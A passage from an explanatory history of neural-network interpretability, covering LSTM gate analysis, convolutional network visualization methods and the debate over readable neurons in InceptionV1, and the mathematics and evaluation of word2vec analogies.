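\text{memory cell:}&\quad c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
\text{hidden activation:}&\quad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, tanh is a similar curve from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If a cell's forget gate stays at 0.99 and its input gate at 0, the cell keeps 82 per cent of its value after 20 steps. With a forget gate of 0.5, it keeps about a millionth.

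The memory equation also made the network easier to inspect. In Elman's network, $U$ mixes all the old activations into every new one, so information can move to a different combination of units at each step. An LSTM cell carries its old value directly into the next step. A fact can therefore stay in the same cells for many steps, and the gates show when the network writes it, keeps it and lets it affect the output. However, the network doesn't have to store one fact per cell.

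### Quotation marks, line endings and sentiment

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux operating system's source code. They then coloured each character by the value of a single cell. One cell switched on inside quotation marks. Another started high at the beginning of each line and fell steadily, which helped the network predict where the line would end. In the source code, cells tracked comments, conditions in "if" statements and the depth of indentation.

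Karpathy estimated in an accompanying blog post that about 5 per cent of cells were interpretable in this way. The researchers picked out these cells by eye, so the other 95 per cent may have encoded things that were harder to recognise or spread over several cells. In *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models* (2018), Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues still described the hidden states of such models as difficult to interpret, and returned to clustering them.

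In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a larger network, a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units, on 82 million Amazon reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte of text, which is usually one character, yet one unit took clearly different values for positive and negative reviews. On a standard set of film reviews, a classifier that used this unit alone was 92.3 per cent accurate, compared with 92.9 per cent for one that used all 4,096. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value while the network wrote new reviews, the reviews became positive or negative to match.

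The unit therefore affects what the network writes, but other units also hold information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the unit and found that a classifier could still detect sentiment almost as well from the remaining ones. A classifier using 100 randomly chosen units did better than one using the sentiment unit alone.

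In *The Emergence of Number and Syntax Units in LSTM Language Models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) removed each of a network's 1,300 units in turn and checked whether the network still matched verbs to distant subjects. Two units mattered most, one for singular subjects and one for plural. After the subject, the relevant unit's forget gate stayed open and its input gate stayed nearly shut until the verb arrived. Elman had found the same singular-plural distinction in 1991, but along a combination of units. Gates and ablation now let researchers locate where this network kept the information and show that the network depended on it.

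### From a compact state to a growing one, and back

A simple recurrent network keeps all its information about earlier inputs in its state, which was 70 numbers in Elman's 1991 network. A researcher who records those numbers has a complete record of what the network has kept, even if they can't interpret much of it. Transformers, which replaced recurrent networks in most language work after 2017, use attention to draw on stored activations for every earlier word instead of one short list that summarizes the past. A transformer with 32 layers that stores two lists of 4,096 numbers per layer for each word holds about 262 million numbers after 1,000 words.

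State-space models brought back a memory of fixed size. In *Mamba* (2023), Gu and Dao update it with a rule that, for one input channel, has the form

$$h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t \cdot h_t$$

The network computes $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ from the current input, so $a_t$ acts much like a forget gate. But there is no S-shaped function between one state and the next, so the effect of an early input on a later output is a simple product. If the state is a single number, $b$ and $c$ are 1, and $a$ is 0.9 at each of the next three steps, the input's weight in the output is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) used such products in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* to draw links between words, like the attention links in a transformer.

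Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, report that transformers and state-space models retrieve information from a text in a similar way. A few parts of the network gather the relevant pieces, and others combine them. State-space models do this less sharply, and replacing one of these parts with a form of attention improved their retrieval.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, used a simpler task in which the model reads a list of paired symbols, then sees the first symbol of one pair and must supply the second. By intervening on activations, they found that transformers link the two symbols as they read each pair, while Mamba links them only at the end. Mamba's success depended on a small component that mixes neighbouring positions before they reach the recurrent state, so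 a researcher who examined only that state would have missed its role. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed extending interpretability methods beyond transformers as an open problem.

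## Convolutional networks: filters and neurons seen as pictures (1980 to 2026)

A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, much as a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step in time. Sharing weights across positions addresses the weakness Rosenblatt admitted in the simple perceptron, which could not carry over what it learned about a shape from one place to another.

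### One filter, many positions

A filter is a small set of weights that the network slides across an image. The 3 × 3 filter below detects vertical edges. The image beside it is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right.

$$
\text{filter}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad
\text{image}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&0&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

To get one output, multiply each weight by the pixel beneath it and add up the nine products. Then slide the filter one pixel along and repeat. The filter fits into this image in two rows of four positions, which gives

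$$\begin{pmatrix}0&3&3&0\\0&3&3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The output is large only where the filter straddles the edge, because the −1s and 1s cancel in an evenly bright area. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, each row of the output becomes 0, 0, 3, 3. A network that has learned to detect an edge in one place can therefore detect it anywhere.

In general, the activation at row $r$ and column $c$ is

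$$y_{r,c}=f\Big(b+\sum_{m}\sum_{i,j} w_{m,i,j}\;x_{m,\,r+i,\,c+j}\Big)$$

Here $i$ and $j$ index the filter's rows and columns, and $m$ indexes the channels of the layer below. The channels of a colour photograph are red, green and blue, while each input channel to a deeper layer is the grid of outputs from one filter in the layer before. Each position in a grid is strictly a separate unit, but they all share the same weights, so researchers usually call the whole grid one neuron.

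Many networks also include pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small block of a grid. Pooling makes the grids smaller and the network less sensitive to small shifts.

### From the Neocognitron to AlexNet

In *Neocognitron* (1980), Kunihiko Fukushima described a network that alternated two kinds of layer, modelled on cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. Some of these cells respond to an edge in one place, while others still respond if the edge shifts. The network learned without labels. When a pattern appeared, the cell with the strongest response in its neighbourhood strengthened its connections from active inputs, and all the cells that shared its weights changed in the same way. After the network was trained on the digits 0 to 4, a different cell in its final layer responded to each digit, even if the digit was moved or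 slightly distorted.

Yann LeCun and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, trained the filters by backpropagation instead. The first hidden layer of their digit reader has 768 units and 19,200 connections to the pixels. These connections share the weights of 12 filters, each 5 × 5, so a researcher has only 300 different weights to read. The network misclassified 5 per cent of the 2,007 digits in its test set.

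The same design worked on ordinary photographs once researchers had enough images and fast enough processors. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), has five convolutional layers, three further layers and about 60 million weights. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its units use the function $f(s)=\max(0,s)$, called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Their entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition averaged the predictions of several such networks. Its top five guesses missed the right answer for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

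They also measured distances between patterns of hidden-layer activations, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg had done with NETtalk. Photographs with similar activations in the last hidden layer often showed the same kind of thing, such as elephants in different poses, even when their pixels had little in common.

### Why only the first layer is a picture

A first-layer filter has one weight for each colour of each pixel it covers, so researchers can display it as a small colour image. Ignoring the bias, the filter computes $w\cdot x$ for an image patch $x$. Among patches of the same overall strength, this is greatest when $x$ is proportional to $w$, so the patch that activates the filter most looks like the filter. AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters show edges at many angles, stripes of different widths and blobs of colour.

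Krizhevsky and colleagues had split the network between two graphics processors that exchanged information only at certain layers. The 48 filters on one processor mostly ignored colour, and the 48 on the other mostly detected it. This division appeared in every training run, whatever the initial random weights, so the wiring encouraged the filters to specialise this way.

A second-layer filter in AlexNet consists of 48 grids of 5 × 5 weights, one for each first-layer filter that feeds into it. If the top-left weight in grid 17 is positive, the pattern from filter 17 raises the second-layer filter's total when it appears in that position. Displaying the filter produces 48 grey squares, and nobody can see at a glance what combination of edges and colours they describe. Deeper filters take their input from units that are themselves hard to describe. ReLUs and pooling also discard information,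 so very different images can produce the same activation.

### Photographs that activate a unit

The simplest alternative is to search for images that activate a unit strongly. For *Rich Feature Hierarchies for Accurate Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation* (2014), Ross Girshick and colleagues ran about 10 million image regions through a network with AlexNet's architecture and displayed the regions that most strongly activated individual units. Some units responded to people or text, others to arrays of dots or shiny reflections. But the top images for a unit may share several properties, and the images alone can't show which of these the unit responds to.

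Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), tried to trace each activation back to the pixels responsible. Their method, deconvolution, works as follows:

1. Run an image through the network and choose one activation in a hidden layer. Set all the others in that layer to zero.
2. Undo each pooling step by putting the value back where the maximum came from. The network has to record these positions on the way up.
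3. Set any negative values to zero, then apply the filters in reverse, so that each value is spread back over the inputs in proportion to the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the signal reaches the pixels.

The resulting pictures showed corners and edges in the second layer, textures and mesh patterns in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer unit seemed unrelated until deconvolution highlighted the grass in the background of each.

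Zeiler and Fergus used these pictures to improve AlexNet. Its first-layer filters mostly captured very fine or very coarse detail, with little in between. The second layer contained false patterns, because the first-layer filters moved four pixels at a time and skipped too much of the image. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the step from four pixels to two. The top-five error of a single network fell from 18.1 to 16.5 per cent.

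They also slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the network's answer changed. In one photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer response was to lettering on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct answer fell most when the square covered a wheel. A strongly active unit can matter less to the answer than a less active one. Mozer and Smolensky had designed their relevance measure to show this.

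### Gradients as heat maps

Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, estimated the effect of every pixel in one backward pass. If $S_c$ is the score that the network gives to category $c$ for an image $I$, then for small changes to the image

$$S_c(I)\approx w\cdot I+b,\qquad w=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}$$

Training uses backpropagation to compute gradients for the weights, but backpropagation can also compute $w$, the gradient of a class score with respect to the input pixels. A saliency map displays the size of $w$ at each pixel, using the largest value across the three colour channels. The map shows where a tiny change would alter the score, which may differ from the effect of removing the object.

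Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that deconvolution is almost the same calculation as backpropagating a gradient and differs only at the ReLUs. Backpropagation passes a gradient through a ReLU only if the unit was active during the forward pass, while deconvolution passes a signal only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, which Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, applies both conditions.

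| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total input on the way up | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Signal arriving on the way down | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Gradient passes on | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| Deconvolution passes on | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Guided backpropagation gives much sharper pictures than the plain gradient, and Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether those pictures reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The plain gradient changed, but the guided picture of a bird still looked like a bird after they had randomised many of the upper layers, even though the network could no longer recognise one. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared the maps with those from networks trained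 on the correct labels.

If a map looks much the same after the network has lost what it learned, it can't explain how the network used that knowledge. Earlier in 2018, Weili Nie, Yang Zhang and Ankit Patel had given a mathematical reason for such maps in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, which showed that guided backpropagation and deconvolution partly reconstruct the input image. The dog faces in Zeiler and Fergus's pictures therefore get some of their clarity from the photographs. This doesn't affect their first-layer findings, which came from the filters themselves, or their results with the grey square.

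Researchers on recurrent networks had already compared trained networks with untrained ones, and Bullinaria had tested probes on random labels. Adebayo and colleagues used the same logic in their tests, but they seem to have rediscovered it rather than taken it from this earlier work.

### Images built to activate a unit

Activation maximisation does without photographs. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, kept the weights fixed and adjusted the input until one unit was as active as possible. In its usual modern form, the method looks for

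$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\,\big(a_k(x)-\lambda R(x)\big)$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the activation of unit $k$ for image $x$, $R$ is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The search starts from noise and repeatedly changes every pixel a little in the direction of the gradient:

$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(a_k(x)-\lambda R(x)\big)$$

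The number $\eta$ is the size of each step. For a first-layer unit, if the overall strength of the image is fixed, the image that activates it most is the filter itself. For deeper units, the search without a penalty tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert describe several remedies. One is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes remain.

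Every part of the finished image is there because it raised the activation, whereas parts of a photograph may have no effect on it. The method can also expose a network's mistakes. When Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka (2015) generated images of dumbbells for their article *Inceptionism*, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached, because the network's training images rarely showed dumbbells without them.

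But the penalty and the starting point also shape the result, so researchers have to guess how much of an image comes from the unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether such images help people predict what will activate a unit. Participants saw either synthetic images or ordinary photographs chosen for a unit, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82 per cent of the time with the synthetic images and 92 per cent with the ordinary photographs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

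### Are single units special?

All of these methods can describe a weighted combination of units as easily as a single unit. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues collected the images with the highest activation for one unit, then the images with the highest total for a random combination of units. The images in each set seemed to share a theme, such as round flowers or white dogs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units were no better than random combinations for inspecting what a layer represents.

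This comparison relied on looking at a handful of images and noticing what they had in common, which people can do with almost any collection. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the impression with a measurement in *Network Dissection*. They assembled 63,305 images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5 per cent of positions, then compared the region above the threshold with the region marked for each concept:

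$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in either region}}$$

If a unit is active over 50 pixels, dogs cover 100, and 30 pixels are in both regions, the score is 30/120 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its score for some concept, over all the images, was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since a unit active over 100 pixels would reach it with only 10 of those pixels on a concept that covers 160.

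Individual units in AlexNet's fifth layer corresponded to human concepts more often than random combinations of units did, contrary to what Szegedy and colleagues had suggested. Rotating the layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of units while keeping all the information, reduced the number of different concept detectors by 80 per cent.

Researchers still can't tell much about a unit's importance to the network from its match with a concept. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Ari Morcos and colleagues ablated units and found that a unit's selectivity for one category was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it.

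### Circuits in InceptionV1

Network Dissection could label a unit but not explain how the network computed it, so researchers had to return to the weights. For *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours examining single neurons and the connections between them in InceptionV1, the network with which Szegedy and a team at Google had won the 2014 ImageNet competition. Once Olah's team knew what the neurons in two neighbouring layers responded to, they could interpret the weights between those layers.

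Their best-supported example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer called 3b. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one angle, and others in the family respond to the same curve at other angles. Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence:

- Images optimised to activate the neurons contain curves.
- The photographs that activate them strongly contain curves at the expected angle.
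- The neurons respond to artificial curves, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When a curve rotates, one neuron's response fades as the next one's grows.
- The incoming weights describe a method for detecting curves.
- Later neurons use the output to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
- Weights that the researchers set by hand, following the same method, largely reproduce the behaviour.

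The weights from an earlier, simpler curve detector to a later one form a 5 × 5 grid. If the two neurons prefer the same angle, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron in effect adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. The weights from detectors of curves facing the opposite way are negative. In the hand-built version, people chose every weight for a known purpose, as in a McCulloch–Pitts net, but they had first learned the method from a trained network.

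Some smaller weights remained unexplained, and the known family of curve detectors was incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes more of them, which fill gaps between the known angles. No single neuron represented these detectors, so researchers needed a sparse autoencoder, which finds combinations of neurons, to identify them.

Another circuit begins with a neuron in layer 4c that detects cars by combining windows in the upper part of its field of view with wheels in the lower part. In the next layer, the network seemed to spread this car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, meaning that a network stores a feature across neurons that mainly detect other things, presumably to fit more features into the neurons it has.

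They also described neuron 55 of layer 4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called neurons like this polysemantic. Images synthesized to activate it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and they said the neuron was responding to these separately, "not some subtle shared feature".

Sejnowski and Rosenberg had reported in 1987 that most of NETtalk's units took part in more than one regularity. The cat-and-car neuron was influential because anyone could see the problem in one picture. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) cites *Zoom In* among the works that led researchers away from studying single neurons.

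### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

In October 2026, Cammarata rejected both examples in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The journalist 高 (2026) describes the new measurements in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Cammarata's team adjusted the optimisation so that synthetic images activated the network along the same paths as real photographs. They looked at what suppressed each neuron most as well as what activated it.

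On this evidence, neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. Fox faces, flames and spreading jets of water activate it too, and round shapes suppress it. The whiskers in the old images would then be a side effect of the method, because optimisation adds whatever raises the activation and ImageNet contains many cats and dogs. About 120 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds.

This is a good explanation for foxes and flames, and the 2020 description doesn't cover them. It fits cat faces and car fronts more obviously than cat legs. Artificial V shapes at a range of angles, without fur or metal, would test it as artificial curves tested the curve detectors.

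Cammarata gives a similar account of the car circuit. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical, and dogs dominated the synthetic images because of the training data. The car signal gains this information about pose and continues to later neurons for both cars and dogs. Cammarata now calls this "ordinary generalization and composition", because no later neuron reads the combination that was supposed to hide the car. According to the essay, this was the only such circuit in *Zoom In*, and Cammarata has never seen another and knows of no other in print.

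This removes the original example of superposition but doesn't refute the hypothesis, which other evidence supports. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with layer 3b cut from 480 neurons to 10, and reports that neurons in the smaller layer did not combine unrelated features. One responded to curves and rings that about ten neurons in the original network, each for different angles, had covered between them. But the hypothesis predicts overlap mainly for features that are rarely active, and curves appear in almost every photograph, so an early layer is a weak test of it.

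### Does architecture decide how readable neurons are?

A network's architecture affects what researchers see inside it. AlexNet's split between two processors separated colour from shape. The article *Weight Banding* shows that several common networks, including InceptionV1, have horizontal stripes in the weights of their last convolutional layer, and that these networks all pool their activations before the final layers. Bau and colleagues found more concept detectors in a network with skip connections, which let information bypass layers, than in InceptionV1 or AlexNet, though that network also had more units in the layer they examined.

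In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, however, Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel (2023) gave people the two-photograph test for units from nine networks and found that none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and some of the most recent were harder. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, David Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar images look to people. Across 835 networks and more than 70 million units, the better a network classified images, the less interpretable its units tended to be. The same trade-off appeared within individual networks during training.

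Cammarata reports almost the opposite. Hardly any neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in a modern network with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026) identifies the modern network as a ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022 that borrows ideas from transformers. It has skip connections, which InceptionV1 lacks. In its standard form, it also applies each large filter to one channel at a time, replaces the ReLU with a smoother function, and rescales activations for each image separately.

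Cammarata's explanation is that the old design made later layers "overflow", and that changes meant to help deep layers learn also made them more readable. Skip connections could plausibly do both. Without a bypass, each layer has to pass on everything later layers need, including information irrelevant to its own task. But comparing two whole designs can't show which differences mattered. Skip connections alone don't seem to be enough, since Dreyer (2024), in *PURE*, found and separated polysemantic units in ResNets, which are built around them. Cammarata might reply that these units also share a property the usual tools miss.

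Zimmermann's nine networks included both InceptionV1 and a ConvNeXt, so the disagreement can't simply come from testing different designs. The studies measured different things.

| | Zimmermann and colleagues | Cammarata |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Existing networks that differ in size, design and sometimes training data | Two designs with similar size and the same training data |
| Neurons | Sampled from many layers | Last layer, for the 99 to 100 per cent figure |
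| Evidence available | Images that activate the unit most and least, or synthetic images | Adjusted synthetic images, strongest and weakest responses, and connections |
| Who judged | Online participants, later a program | Researchers who had studied the networks for months |
| Standard | Choosing which of two new images activates the unit more | Whether the neuron is easy to interpret |

Each standard can produce errors that the other would avoid. If a neuron's sample images show cats and cars, participants in Zimmermann's test can correctly choose a new picture of a car without knowing what cats and cars have in common, so a truly polysemantic neuron could score well. A neuron for objects that face the camera might score badly because participants would look for a familiar object, though a specialist would find the neuron easy to interpret. But a specialist who expects each neuron to have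 a unifying theme can usually think of one, especially with a term as broad as "V shape".

Size may also explain part of the conflict, though Cammarata's results suggest that size alone should not have made Zimmermann's ConvNeXt harder to interpret. That ConvNeXt was more than ten times as large as InceptionV1, whereas Cammarata kept size constant for the main comparison. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them largely readable. Smaller versions had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and larger ones had a neuron for each kind.

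Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in showing that people can understand neural networks. In its statement *on optimism for interpretability*, the company presents the field as a way to engineer advanced AI systems. Its commercial interest is a reason to want outsiders to judge the work, and Cammarata has made the retrained network available for anyone to browse. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and extends its argument to language models, as do Tigges, Kowal and colleagues in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026).

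Reactions to the essay were divided. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also objected that the essay used the word "readable" too loosely.

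The controlled comparison is the strongest part of Cammarata's case, because Zimmermann's networks differed in so many ways. Its scoring is weaker, but Zimmermann's automated test could easily replace it. If the modern network also beat the original InceptionV1 on that test, with size and training data held constant, that would be strong evidence that architecture makes a large difference. If it lost, most of the improvement would probably come from what the researchers were willing to count as one thing.

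## Word vectors: meanings as directions (2003 to 2026)

Hinton's family-tree network represented each of 24 people as a pattern over six hidden units. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues cited that work and applied the idea to a vocabulary of about 17,000 words.

### A list of numbers for every word

Their network predicts the next word in a text from the few words before it. A table gives every word in the vocabulary its own list of 30 to 100 numbers, called its word vector. The network joins the vectors of the preceding words into one long list $x$ and computes a score for every possible next word:

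$$s = b + Wx + U\tanh(d + Hx), \qquad P(w)=\frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

$H$ and $d$ are the weights and biases of a hidden layer, and $U$ and $W$ connect the hidden layer and the word vectors to the output. The second formula, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the word vectors along with the other parameters. A word's vector is the set of weights leading out of that word's input unit, so a researcher can read it without running the network.

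Bengio and colleagues wanted the network to generalise to new sentences. If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room". On a collection of about a million words, the predictions of the best model based on counting word sequences were as uncertain as a choice among 312 equally likely words. Averaging the network's predictions with those from a simple table of three-word sequences cut this number to 252.

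They left interpreting the vectors for future work. They also warned that a single vector probably represents ambiguous words poorly, since "bank" gets the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a place that holds money.

### word2vec

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov, Chen and colleagues removed the hidden layer, which took up most of the computing time, so they could train on billions of words. One of their two designs, skip-gram, predicts the words around a given word. They released the software as word2vec.

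In skip-gram, each word $w$ has a vector $v_w$ for when it is the current word and another, $v'_w$, for when it is a neighbour. Softmax would need a score for every word in the vocabulary at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with an easier task called negative sampling, in which the network has to tell a real neighbour $c$ from $k$ randomly chosen words $n_1,\dots,n_k$. For each real pair, training tries to maximise

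$$\log\sigma(v'_c\cdot v_w)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-v'_{n_i}\cdot v_w)$$

where $\sigma$ is again the S-shaped curve. Each step changes $v_w$ in proportion to

$$\big(1-\sigma(v'_c\cdot v_w)\big)\,v'_c-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma(v'_{n_i}\cdot v_w)\,v'_{n_i}$$

Suppose "king" occurs next to "throne" and the product of their vectors is 2, while the one random word is "carrot" and the product of its vector with that of "king" is 1. The vector for "king" then moves towards "throne" by 0.12 times the "throne" vector and away from "carrot" by 0.73 times the "carrot" vector. Words that occur next to the same neighbours are pulled in the same directions, so they end up with similar vectors.

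### King, man, woman and queen

Earlier in 2013, Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig had unexpectedly found that if they took a recurrent network's vector for "king", subtracted the vector for "man" and added the vector for "woman", the closest word to the result was "queen". They measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $a\cdot b/(\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

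The vectors below are invented. With them, king − man + woman is (4, 2, 5).

| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with (4, 2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| man | 4, 1, 0 | 0.65 |
| woman | 4, 2, 0 | 0.67 |
| king | 4, 1, 5 | 0.99 |
| queen | 3, 3, 5 | 0.98 |
| throne | 0, 2, 5 | 0.80 |

The closest word is "king". The standard method returns "queen" only because it first excludes the three words in the question, as both word2vec papers did.

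Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 about grammar, such as plurals and comparatives. Only the exact word counted as correct. They compared four kinds of network, all trained on the same text and using 640 numbers to represent each word.

| Source of the vectors | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Network similar to that of Bengio and colleagues | 23% | 53% |
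| word2vec, predicting a word from its neighbours | 24% | 64% |
| word2vec, skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

A larger skip-gram model, trained on six billion words with no explicit instruction about capitals or plurals, answered 65.6 per cent of all the questions correctly. Random guessing would almost never succeed with such a large vocabulary.

### The table behind the vectors

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what skip-gram with negative sampling learns to store. Suppose a text yields a million pairs of neighbouring words. "King" is the current word in 1,000 of them, and "throne" is the neighbour in 500. By chance the two would appear together 0.5 times, but they appear together 50 times. With $k=5$, negative sampling adds about 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 fake pairs of "king" and "throne". Since 50 of the resulting 52.5 pairs are real, the best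 probability for the network to give that such a pair is real is 0.952, which it gives when $v_w\cdot v'_c$ is 3.0.

In general, if $\#$ stands for a count and $|D|$ for the total number of pairs, the best value is

$$v_w\cdot v'_c=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k$$

The first term, pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict. Linguists had been using tables of this measure for decades. Training therefore compresses such a table into two short lists of numbers per word. The table in Levy and Goldberg's experiments had about 36 billion cells, too many to reproduce perfectly, and training gave more weight to pairs that occur often.

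The formula also shows what an offset between two words means. Subtracting the equation for "king" from the one for "queen" leaves

$$(v_{\text{queen}}-v_{\text{king}})\cdot v'_c=\log\frac{P(c\mid\text{queen})}{P(c\mid\text{king})}$$

If "she" is ten times as common near "queen" as near "king", and ten times as common near "woman" as near "man", then the offset from "king" to "queen" and the offset from "man" to "woman" have the same dot product with the vector for "she". An analogy works well when this holds for most neighbouring words. Mikolov and colleagues used similar reasoning to explain their finding that adding the vectors for "Vietnam" and "capital" gives a result close to the vector for "Hanoi". Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, which favours words that are likely in both contexts.

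As with Elman's word clusters, much of what researchers found in the vectors was already in the word counts. Levy and Goldberg matched skip-gram on tests of word similarity by compressing the table directly, though skip-gram still did better on analogies.

### How much of the score comes from the offset?

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed the question words as answers. For problems of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?", the closest word was the third question word, here "king", in 93 per cent of cases and the second, "woman", in another 5 per cent.

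Discarding those words creates a different problem, because the method may then simply return the nearest neighbour of "king". In the invented example, that neighbour is "queen", and the method still returns it if the offset is subtracted instead of added. Linzen found that this happens with real vectors too. On one set of vectors, the full method scored 60 per cent. Returning the third word's nearest neighbour scored about 24 per cent, and adding the second and third words without subtracting the first scored about 31. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70 per cent of the time, and subtracting the offset was right 45 per cent of the time.

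Linzen also reversed the questions. A consistent offset should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy fell from 69 per cent on city-to-state questions to 17 per cent on state-to-city questions. Some of this failure is unavoidable because Chicago and Springfield have different vectors, and no single offset can lead from both of them exactly to Illinois.

Word vectors did less well on other tests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a rival set of word vectors, had a reported score of 75 per cent on analogies but scored under 30 per cent on a larger and more varied test. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, found that the offsets matched people's judgements much better for some relations than for others.

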